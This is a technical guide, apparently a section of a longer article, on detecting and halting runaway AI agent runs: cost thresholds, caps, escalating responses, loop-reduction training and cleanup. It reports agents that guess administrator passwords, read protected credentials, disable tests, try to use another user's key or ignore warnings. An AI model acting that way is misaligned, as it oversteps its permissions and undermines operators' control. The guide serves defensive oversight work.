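With *F* = $40 and *R* = $200, the threshold is 40/240, or about 17%. In the example, 38% of the detector's alarms are correct, so the harness should halt a run when the alarm fires. Over 1,000 runs, halting saves 18 × $200 = $3,600 and loses about 29 × $40, or roughly $1,200. If only 0.5% of runs were runaways, 13% of the alarms would be correct, which is below the threshold, and halting would lose a net $290 or so per 1,000 runs.

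*R* includes only what the run would still spend, because halting it can't recover money already spent. *R* therefore depends on when something else would stop the run. If a spend cap leaves the run only $50, *R* can't exceed $50, and the threshold rises to 44%. Halting the runs flagged by the same detector would now lose about $280 per 1,000 runs, so the operator would do better to let flagged runs continue to the cap. Halting a run requires stronger evidence when the cap is tight, and a detector is most useful on long jobs, which need generous caps.

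If the harness pauses a run and saves its work, a false alarm only delays the run and takes a few minutes of somebody's time. The table uses an assumed cost of $5 per false alarm.

| Situation | *F* | *R* | Halt or pause above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Halt, $200 at risk | $40 | $200 | 17% |
| Halt, $50 left under the cap | $40 | $50 | 44% |
| Halt, $10 left under the cap | $40 | $10 | 80% |
| Pause, $200 at risk | $5 | $200 | 2.4% |
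| Pause, $10 left under the cap | $5 | $10 | 33% |

The reviewer's time also costs money when the alarm is correct. Counting that time for both correct and false alarms raises the threshold from 2.4% to 5/200, or 2.5%, provided the reviewer always decides correctly. A pause can be a minor interruption, as it was in the port of Bun. About two minutes into one workflow, the agents began to undo each other's changes. Sumner had the instructions changed, and the workflow resumed.

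The formula covers only spending, so an operator should add other damage to *R*. The accounting agent disrupted live transactions, which may have cost the company more than the calls did. An agent that can delete data or send payments should have a lower threshold than its token costs alone would justify.

Each detector rule also needs its own *p*, because four identical failing calls are stronger evidence of a loop than three similar searches. Monitors that predict failure early in a run have identified bad attempts little better than chance, so their alarms will seldom justify stopping a run that has plenty of value left.

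### Record runs and set caps

An operator can estimate most of these quantities from ordinary runs. For each run, the harness should record the type of task, the model, the harness version, the number of steps, the cost, the duration, the outcome, and what ended the run. It should also record the highest count that each detector reached. The operator can then test different limits against these records without running the agents again. For example, if healthy runs on one type of task never made more than six identical calls, a limit that stops a run at the seventh would not have interrupted any of them.

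Each task type needs its own records. Suppose 900 of 1,000 successful runs answer support tickets for under $1 each, and the other 100 reorganise code for $5 to $30. A cap at the 95th percentile of all runs would stop the 50 most expensive runs, which are half of the code jobs.

Each model also needs its own records. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models from the same family on SWE-Bench. The median run took 39 to 42 turns with Nemotron-3 30B and 70 to 74 turns with the larger Nemotron-3 550B. A 60-turn cap would be above the smaller model's median but would stop more than half of the larger model's runs.

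The cap should be based on the most expensive successful runs, because one based on the average would be too low for long tasks. A reasonable starting point is the 99th percentile of the cost of successful runs, plus a margin. Multiplying a typical cost per turn by the number of turns in a long run gives too low a figure. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the cost of coding runs grew with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much.

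Estimating the 99th percentile takes more data than many operators have. With 100 successful runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that all of them fall below the true 99th percentile. With 300 runs, the chance is 5%. Until there are a few hundred successful runs, the operator could set the cap at twice the cost of the most expensive one, if the budget allows it.

Some researchers set much lower limits to save money. *EET* (2026), which uses experience from past runs to end new ones early, compares itself with a method by Gao and Peng that stops an agent at the 25th percentile of past turn counts and extends the limit once, to the 50th. If new runs resembled the old ones, the extended limit would still cut off half of them. That suits an operator who wants cheap attempts and can accept many failures, but it is far too strict for stopping runaways. The extension is a good idea at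 a higher limit. A harness could check for progress at the 95th percentile and let the run continue to the final cap only if it finds some.

*EET* also shows that tight control need not reduce success when it responds to the individual run. With GPT-5-mini, its method cut the cost of an agent called Trae by 28%, and the agent still resolved 66.2% of issues, the same share as before. The method cut mini-SWE-agent's cost by 19%, and that agent's success rate rose by one percentage point.

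Published test results are a poor substitute for the operator's own records because they usually don't show how long the successful runs were allowed to continue. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 57 did not state a turn cap, 57 did not state a cost cap, and 42 did not state a token budget.

### Test the detectors before they can halt anything

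Once the caps are in place, the operator can record the detectors' alarms without acting on them. Runaway agents will keep spending during this period, so it is safest to begin with low-risk tasks.

A person should then review the alarms and decide which runs were actually stuck. The fewer alarms there are, the less precise the estimate. If 4 out of 10 are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 69% (a 95% confidence interval), and the low end barely clears the threshold in the example. If 18 out of 47 are correct, the range is 26% to 53%, and halting is clearly worthwhile. An alarm may be correct even if the run later succeeds, since an agent can waste $100 before finishing a task worth $10.

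The reviewer should also read some runs that raised no alarm, especially those that reached a cap, to find failures the detector missed. In the example there would be only two such failures among 953 runs, so a random sample would probably contain neither.

Real runaways are too rare for a precise measure of the catch rate. Catching 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. Developers can create more cases by injecting known loops, for example:

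- a search tool that always returns an empty list
- two tests that can never pass at the same time
- a log whose only change is the time of day
- a reviewing agent that rejects every draft

Tests should start each injected loop at several points, such as step 5, step 100 and just after context compression, which makes some detectors lose their history. They should also include healthy runs that look suspicious, such as a batch of similar edits or a build that prints nothing for half an hour. Developers tend to invent loops their detector already recognises, so a high score shows that the rules work as intended, but the detection rate in real use may be lower. Developers should therefore add new runaways from ordinary work to the test set.

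The operator can then enforce the rules whose alarms pass the break-even test and leave the others as warnings. The operator has to repeat the procedure when the model or the harness changes, and keep monitoring long runs even when nothing obvious has changed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention, and that this figure stayed fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose steadily across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. An operator who tracked only the median would have missed the change, and a 25-minute deadline would have stopped more and more legitimate work.

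### Past caps hide the longest runs

Recorded runs are misleading if an earlier cap cut off the longest ones. For example, the data in *TurnCost* came from a collection that excluded every run that reached the step limit, even if the agent had already fixed the problem. *TurnCost* acknowledges that this removes the longest runs and may hide agents that reread a large log until their steps ran out.

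The error can grow if an operator sets caps from such data. Suppose the harness records only runs that finish, and the operator resets the cap every month to the 99th percentile of those runs. Each reset cuts off the longest 1% of the remaining runs. After ten months, the cap stops almost 10% of the runs that would have finished under the original cap, although the tasks have not changed and every monthly report shows a false-halt rate of about 1%.

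The harness should therefore keep the capped runs in its records and mark them as unfinished. Suppose an operator assigned a cap of 100 steps to 100 runs and a cap of 300 steps to another 100, at random:

| Cap | Finished by step 100 | Finished between steps 101 and 300 | Stopped by the cap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 steps | 70 | – | 30 |
| 300 steps | 68 | 24 | 8 |

An operator who ignored the capped runs would see that 138 of the 162 finished runs took at most 100 steps, and conclude that 85% of runs finish within 100 steps. The true figure is 138 out of 200, or 69%.

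The operator can combine both groups to estimate how many runs need more than 300 steps. Of all 200 runs, 62 (31%) were unfinished at step 100. Of the 32 that could continue, 8 (25%) were still unfinished at step 300. So about 8% of runs (0.31 × 0.25) need more than 300 steps. This is called the Kaplan–Meier method. It fails if the operator gave the higher cap to the harder tasks, because the runs that continued would then be unlike the ones that stopped at step 100.

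If a cap has applied to every run, the operator has to let some runs go past it to learn how many would have succeeded. Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs reach a 100-step cap. The harness could pick 30 of those at random and allow them 300 steps. If 12 of the 30 then succeed, about 24 of the 60 would have succeeded with the higher cap, so the 100-step cap was wrongly halting about 2.4% of all runs. The experiment adds at most 200 steps to each of the 30 runs, and a spend cap can limit the bill. Repeating it with a few runs each month would show whether the cap is still high enough.

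## Choose what happens when a limit or detector trips

When a limit or detector trips, the harness can start with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, instead of halting the run at once, and use a more severe one if the trouble continues. The table lists six responses from mildest to most severe. Its dollar figures come from step 100 of the earlier 200-step example, with caching and without output tokens.

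| Response | What it costs | Trip condition that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | About half a cent for a 200-token message | Two or three repeats, or a stretch without progress |
| Refuse the repeated call | The model still writes each refused call, and the harness may block a useful check | An exact repeat, if nothing has happened in between that could change the result |
| Change the context or model | About $1.04 to load the history into another model's cache, instead of 5 cents for an ordinary step | A loop that continues after a warning or begins after context compression |
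| Pause and ask a person | A few minutes of someone's time, the delay, and anything that bills during the pause | A block that only outside help can remove, or a spend cap reached by a run that is still progressing |
| Save partial work and stop | The rest of the task | A hard cap, a failed trial after a pause, or no reply from a person |
| Revoke access | Half-finished actions, and disruption to other work that uses the same key | Attempts to get around a control, harmful actions, or spending that continues after a halt |

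This order is only a default. An agent that is paying the wrong supplier should lose access to the payment system at the first alarm, while one that rereads a log can safely get several warnings.

### Warnings and stated budgets

A warning is easy to add, but the agent may carry on anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with a search tool that could fail silently and return paragraphs about other questions. When asked to rate each result, models called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Showing three small models a running count of useless results did not make them use that evidence to decide when to stop. When the prompt included a stopping rule, models followed it only partly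 or not at all.

A harness can also show the agent how much of its budget is left before it reaches a limit. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) told web-search agents how many searches and page visits they had used and how many remained. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. With this counter and ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as it did with 100 calls and no counter, at 31% lower cost.

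Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, found no such benefit in a test with a placebo, which was a sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations. A small open coding model repaired 136 short programs four times under each condition, with a cap that left room for about two attempts per repair.

| Condition | Success |
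|---|---:|
| No tight cap, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |

Without the placebo, the researchers would have credited the budget sentence with a gain of 4.4 points. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place.

Liu and colleagues had no placebo, so some of their gain may come from the extra text, which also included advice on how to use the budget. But both results may be right. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its remaining actions exactly, while models are poor at estimating tokens. Their tasks also left little to plan, because each turn was just another attempt at the repair.

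Telling a model its budget can encourage waste. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told small models that they had eight actions, the models mostly answered on the last one. With sixteen, they made about twice as many calls to a failing tool and were no more successful. Models may also ignore the budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs before it was trained with budget feedback, and more often afterwards.

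Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown meant to help Claude finish gracefully, for example by reporting its findings before the tokens run out. Anthropic calls the budget a soft hint, and Claude may exceed it. The countdown also includes each token only once, even if the provider bills for it every time Claude rereads it, so an operator can't convert the countdown directly into dollars. A harness that uses it therefore still needs its own cap.

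Agents are also slow to recognise that they will fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed runs by five leading models and asked the models at each turn how much budget the task still needed, or whether it was impossible. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent's report that it can't finish is therefore a good reason to pause and check, but the harness shouldn't wait for one.

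### Refusing repeats, and DeLoop

If a call exactly repeats an earlier one and nothing relevant has changed, the harness can return the earlier result with a note instead of running the call again. This is useful when the tool is expensive or sends something to the outside world. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that it does much less to reduce the model's bill.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ran on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many small tool calls. When the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions and the six latest messages and replaced the rest with a summary. This raised the share of runs with at least one repeat from 29.0% to 57.3%. When the harness summarized at 2,048 tokens instead, the share was 64.7%.

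Runs with a repeat failed more often in all six models for which the researchers compared failure rates. Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs with a repeat and 68% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. As in the earlier studies of loops, task difficulty may explain part of the gap, so the researchers' tests of interrupting the loop are more informative. All the controls below used the same compression on 300 tasks.

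| Control on Qwen3-8B | Runs with a repeat | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Refuse exact repeats | 46.7%, counting refused calls | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| Ask the model to reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
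| DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |

The harness that refused repeated calls blocked most of them, but the model still attempted them in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the control. Ending stuck runs cut token use by a tenth but reduced successes by more than a tenth, so tokens per solved task rose slightly. The researchers tested each control once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

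DeLoop trains the model to avoid repeats, using its own runs as the source of examples. The researchers run the agent with compression and find every repeat. For each one, they make a training pair from three pieces of the same run:

- the history just before the repeat, which serves as the prompt
- the repeat itself, which serves as the rejected action
- the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call, which serves as the chosen action

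For example, an agent was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server as visited. It later marked the server. The pair is used to train the model to prefer marking the server where it had repeated the search. If an agent never escapes a loop, that loop provides no pair.

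The researchers then use direct preference optimisation, a method that makes one response more likely than another after the same prompt. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β(*c* − *r*)),

where *c* is the change in the log-probability of the chosen action since training began, *r* is the same change for the rejected action, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling factor, here 0.05. The loss falls when the model comes to favour the chosen action over the repeat more than it did originally. Nobody has to label successful runs, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

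The pairing matters, because training only on the chosen actions left repeats in 37.7% of runs. The model trained on pairs still rechecked things that could have changed, and 69.8% of its repeated calls returned something new, up from 29.9%.

Part of the saving comes from answering sooner. At points where the original agent had looped, the trained model gave a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered fastest, both versions solved 30.1% of runs, but the trained model took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0.

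For the 8-billion-parameter model, then, removing most of the loops saved money without solving many more tasks. Larger models gained more:

| Model | Runs with a repeat, before and after training | Success, before and after training | Success of the untrained model with its full history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 54.0% |
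| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 46.7% |

At all three sizes, the untrained model with its full history still solved more tasks than the trained model with a compressed one. An operator who can compress later should probably try that first. The 4,096-token limit is also far below the 150,000-token default in Anthropic's compaction, so loops may increase much less in ordinary use. The trained models are small by current standards, and operators can use DeLoop only with models they can train. A version trained on more varied pairs reduced loops in four other environments, but success fell slightly in two of them.

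### Change what the model reads, or which model reads it

*DeLoop* also includes a test that is useful to operators who can't train their model. At 300 points in compressed runs, the researchers either kept or deleted the record of the last completed call. The model immediately repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. At another set of points where the agent had looped, a one-line statement of the call and its result worked almost as well as the full record. The repeat rate was 17.6% with the statement, 15.3% with the full record and 43.3% with neither.

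A harness that cuts a loop out of the history should therefore replace it with a line such as "Three searches for this function returned no matches." Rolling back this way is cheap while the cache lasts, because the text before the loop stays the same. But a record doesn't always prevent repeats, which still occurred in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs with summaries that listed past actions.

The harness can also restrict the model's choices. Zhang, Wan and colleagues had it remove every action except the final answer after five useless results in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The harness forced an answer on 284 questions, and the model got 114 of them right. Without the restriction, it had answered only one of the 284 at that point. This works when the model may already know the answer. A coding agent that has not yet found the bug needs a different tool, new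 information or a stronger model.

Switching models costs more because the new model has no cached history, but it is worth trying when a cheaper model has ignored a warning and the rest of the task is valuable. Another option is to start the agent afresh, preferably with its earlier edits available.

### When the agent needs outside help

Some runs get stuck on a problem the agent has no permission to fix. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents respond by adding twelve kinds of fault to 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six kinds needed outside help, such as a source folder the agent could not change. Three prevented testing but still allowed a repair, two went away after a retry, and in the last the reported bug was already gone. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

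For each fault, the researchers defined what evidence would give an agent good reason to stop. A single error was not enough. With the locked folder, the agent also had to check who owned it or try and fail to change its permissions. The agents could always end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. In half the runs, they also had a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it.

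When a fault needed outside help, 98.6% of the runs without the help tool collected enough evidence, after an average of 7.5 steps. The agents then mostly carried on:

| After the evidence was sufficient | Without the help tool | With the help tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued until the harness's limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
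| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. All those the researchers detected came after the evidence was sufficient, so a timely pause protects against unsafe requests as well as overspending.

The evidence appeared in 98.6% of runs, though some models may not have understood it. But the agents that Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested usually judged useless results correctly and kept searching anyway, which suggests that a lack of understanding is not the main problem.

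The help tool sometimes led agents to stop too early. In ten runs, they asked for help and submitted no repair, although the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A harness can reduce such mistakes by requiring a retry before it accepts a request for help.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. When the monitor detected a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused permission change, it prompted the model to review what work was still possible and supplied a partly completed help request. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs with a help request rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the fault, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without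 faults hardly changed.

This reminder worked much better than the one in *DeLoop*, perhaps because it included specific evidence and a useful next step. But both studies used small models, and here a script could remove the faults. In real work, a person may need an hour to find out what is wrong.

The request for help also has to give its reader enough information to act. A model judged 74.1% of the requests sufficient for this. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. The harness can supply this information by attaching the code changes, the latest test results and the amount spent.

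### Pause, stop or revoke access

A pause also suits an agent that reaches its spending cap while still making progress. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this on Anthropic's hosted agents. An agent researching a market with a 10-cent cap was paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before it had written anything. Once Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished for a total of $1.83. Ending the session instead of pausing it would have wasted the first 12 cents.

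Some runs are worth the extra money. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness stopped many agents at 5 million tokens, and some produced substantially better results when the researchers let them continue. Other agents did badly with most of their budget unspent, so reaching the cap isn't by itself a reason to raise it. Whoever decides whether to raise the cap should see what the run has achieved since the last checkpoint.

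*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, lists reasons besides spending to ask for a decision: missing evidence, repeated contradictory observations and requests that exceed the agent's permitted autonomy. Every request needs a deadline, because an agent that is paused and forgotten can hold files and servers indefinitely.

If nobody replies, or the case for continuing is weak, the harness should save the work and stop. It can reserve money for a final call in which the model describes the remaining work. In the example at step 100, it would need to reserve at least $1.04 in case the cache has expired. If that call is too expensive, the harness can still save the files, test results and trajectory without the model.

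The saved record should include the reason the run ended. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses five outcomes: done, halted, paused, killed and error. A halted run used up its budget without passing the check, whereas an error means that the check could not return a verdict. Only "done" indicates anything about the quality of the result. If the harness recorded every ending as "failed", a retry program could restart a halted run as if a brief server outage had stopped it.

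Revoking access helps when stopping the agent may not be enough. An agent may have written a script that keeps calling a paid service, or copied a key to a sub-agent on another machine. Disabling the key stops both. But it can leave a database change half-finished, and if other agents use the same key, it stops them too. Each run should therefore have its own keys, with only the permissions its task needs.

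### A half-open state for agents

After a pause, the operator needs to test whether the agent can now make progress before giving it the whole remaining budget. The operator can copy the half-open state of an ordinary circuit breaker, which allows a trial call after a wait. *HiveMind* (2026), which schedules model calls for many agents at once, waits ten seconds before that call.

Since a wait alone rarely helps a stuck agent, something has to change first, such as a renewed key, a corrected instruction or a different tool. The trial should also last several steps, because one successful call shows little about the task. In simplified Python:

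```python
def half_open(run, change, allowance, target):
    if change is None or run.trials >= 2:
        return close(run)
    run.trials += 1
    restore(run.checkpoint, note=change)
    work(run, allowance, until=target)
    if target.reached(run):
        run.cap = run.approved_cap    # includes money already spent
        return carry_on(run)
    return pause(run)
```

The checkpoint should come from before the loop and contain the history, the files, the test results and a list of actions outside the harness. `target` is the sign of progress, which somebody has to define before the trial begins. The harness should be able to verify it, as with a new passing test or another reconciled record, and a healthy agent should be able to achieve it within the allowance. `trials` prevents endless pausing and resuming.

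The allowance has to cover the cost of restarting. Suppose the checkpoint is just before step 96 of the 200-step example and the cache has expired. The first call must write 200,000 tokens back to the cache, which costs $1.00. Nine more steps bring the input cost to about $1.46. A 50-cent allowance would end the trial before the agent had done anything.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a similar idea in their work on denial-of-wallet attacks. Each run began with a cap of $0.10, and the harness raised it to $0.13 and then $0.16 only after verifying milestones in the task, not on claims of progress from the model or its tools. This staged budget did better than a fixed $0.10 cap in nine of 21 comparisons, and the outcomes did not differ in the other 12. In those nine, the fixed cap had interrupted the run after nine of its ten milestones. But the staged budget also allowed more spending, so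 the higher limit alone could explain the result.

### One case from alarm to resumption or closure

In this invented case, an agent with a $15 spending cap is updating a billing program to use a new version of a library, and 34 of the program's 40 tests pass. The costs again exclude output tokens.

| Time | What happens | Spent so far |
|---|---|---:|
| 14:00 | In steps 96 to 98, the agent requests a file from the package server three times. Each time the server replies that the key has expired. The harness issues a warning. | $3.08 |
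| 14:01 | At step 99 the agent makes the same request. The harness refuses it and returns the earlier error. | $3.13 |
| 14:02 | At step 100 the agent tries to read another user's key. The harness blocks this and pauses the run. | $3.18 |
| 14:03 | The harness stops two sub-agents, saves the work and sends a request to the engineer on duty, with a deadline of 18:00. | $3.18 |
| 14:20 | The engineer renews the key and approves a trial of ten steps and $2.50. | $3.18 |

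A warning was enough at 14:00 because the server might have recovered. By 14:02 the agent had ignored the warning and the refusal, and was trying to use someone else's key. The harness could have revoked the agent's access then, but it had already blocked the attempt, so a pause was enough.

The engineer defines progress as getting one of the six failing tests to pass without breaking any of the other 34. Before paying for a model call, the harness downloads the file itself to check that the new key works. It then restores the checkpoint from before step 96 and adds a note: "The package key had expired. It was renewed at 14:20, and the download now works."

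If the agent can continue, it might install the library and get three more tests to pass by the sixth step of the trial. The run has now cost about $4.43. The harness restores the original $15 cap, which leaves $10.57 to spend.

If no further test passes in ten steps, the harness pauses the run again, at a total cost of about $4.64. The engineer finds that the new library no longer has a function that the six tests need. Another trial would achieve nothing until somebody decides how to replace that function, so the engineer closes the run. The harness keeps the code changes, lists the six failing tests, cancels the remaining jobs and withdraws the run's key. Without these controls, the agent could have spent the other $10.36.

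### Clean up after a halt

Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents or the jobs it has queued. The harness should first mark the whole run as halted in shared storage, and every sub-agent and job should check that mark before each step. The harness can then cancel them one by one. If it cancelled the sub-agents before marking the run, the main agent could start replacements. Calls already in progress may still finish, so the harness should wait for their costs before it reports a final total.

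Actions outside the harness need a separate check. Restoring a checkpoint can bring back an old version of a file, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. The hardest case is an action whose outcome is unknown. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. If the restored agent sends the payment again, the bank may pay the supplier twice.

Agent libOS, the experimental runtime from the section on spending, records each such action before sending it. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the runtime marks the action that way and does not simply repeat it. If the outside service supports receipts, the runtime can request one. Otherwise, the action waits for attention. An ordinary harness can keep a similar record and give it to both the reviewer and the resumed agent.

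Pausing an agent can still be expensive if its rented servers keep running. The DN42 agent's servers cost about $270 an hour, so a 16-hour overnight pause would have cost more than $4,300. When the harness creates a server, disk or other paid resource, it should label that resource with the run's identifier. After a halt, it can copy any data worth keeping, shut the resources down and confirm with the cloud provider that they are gone. A shutdown time set in advance protects against the harness crashing before it shuts them down.

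Automatic restarts can undo a halt without anybody noticing. By default, Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, restarts a program that exits. A job queue may hand an unfinished job to another worker, and a scheduler may start the same task again the next morning. If the harness keeps its counters only in memory, each restart also resets the agent's budget.

The halt and the total spent should therefore be in lasting storage, and the program should read them before its first model call. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), no later event can change a "failed" or "cancelled" state, which is a good rule for a closed run. To retry the task, somebody can start a new run that refers to the old one and adds to the same spending total. A paused run needs a different state, because an authorised person must still be able to resume it.

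The agent should never substitute for that person. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes temporary halts, which software may clear within a limited number of attempts, from persistent ones, which need a decision from outside the software that runs the agent. A harness could resume a run automatically after a server recovers, but require a person to approve more money or wider permissions. It should also record refused requests separately from unanswered ones, so that another program doesn't keep resending the refused ones.

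For Anthropic's hosted sessions, Avilla suggests that a supervising program receive a message when a session reaches its cap and decide whether to raise it. This is convenient for small increases, but if the supervisor approves every increase, the cap only delays spending, so the supervisor needs its own limit on the number and total size of increases. A company might let the supervisor add $5 once, let the engineer on duty double the cap, and leave anything larger to whoever pays the bill. Each increase should have a named approver, a reason and a new fixed amount. Removing the cap to finish an urgent job is riskier, because a hosted session's budget can't be restored once it's removed.

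If the operator revoked a key after a checkpoint, resuming the run from that checkpoint must also not make the key valid again. Agent libOS gives a restored agent only the permissions that it had at the checkpoint and that are still in force.
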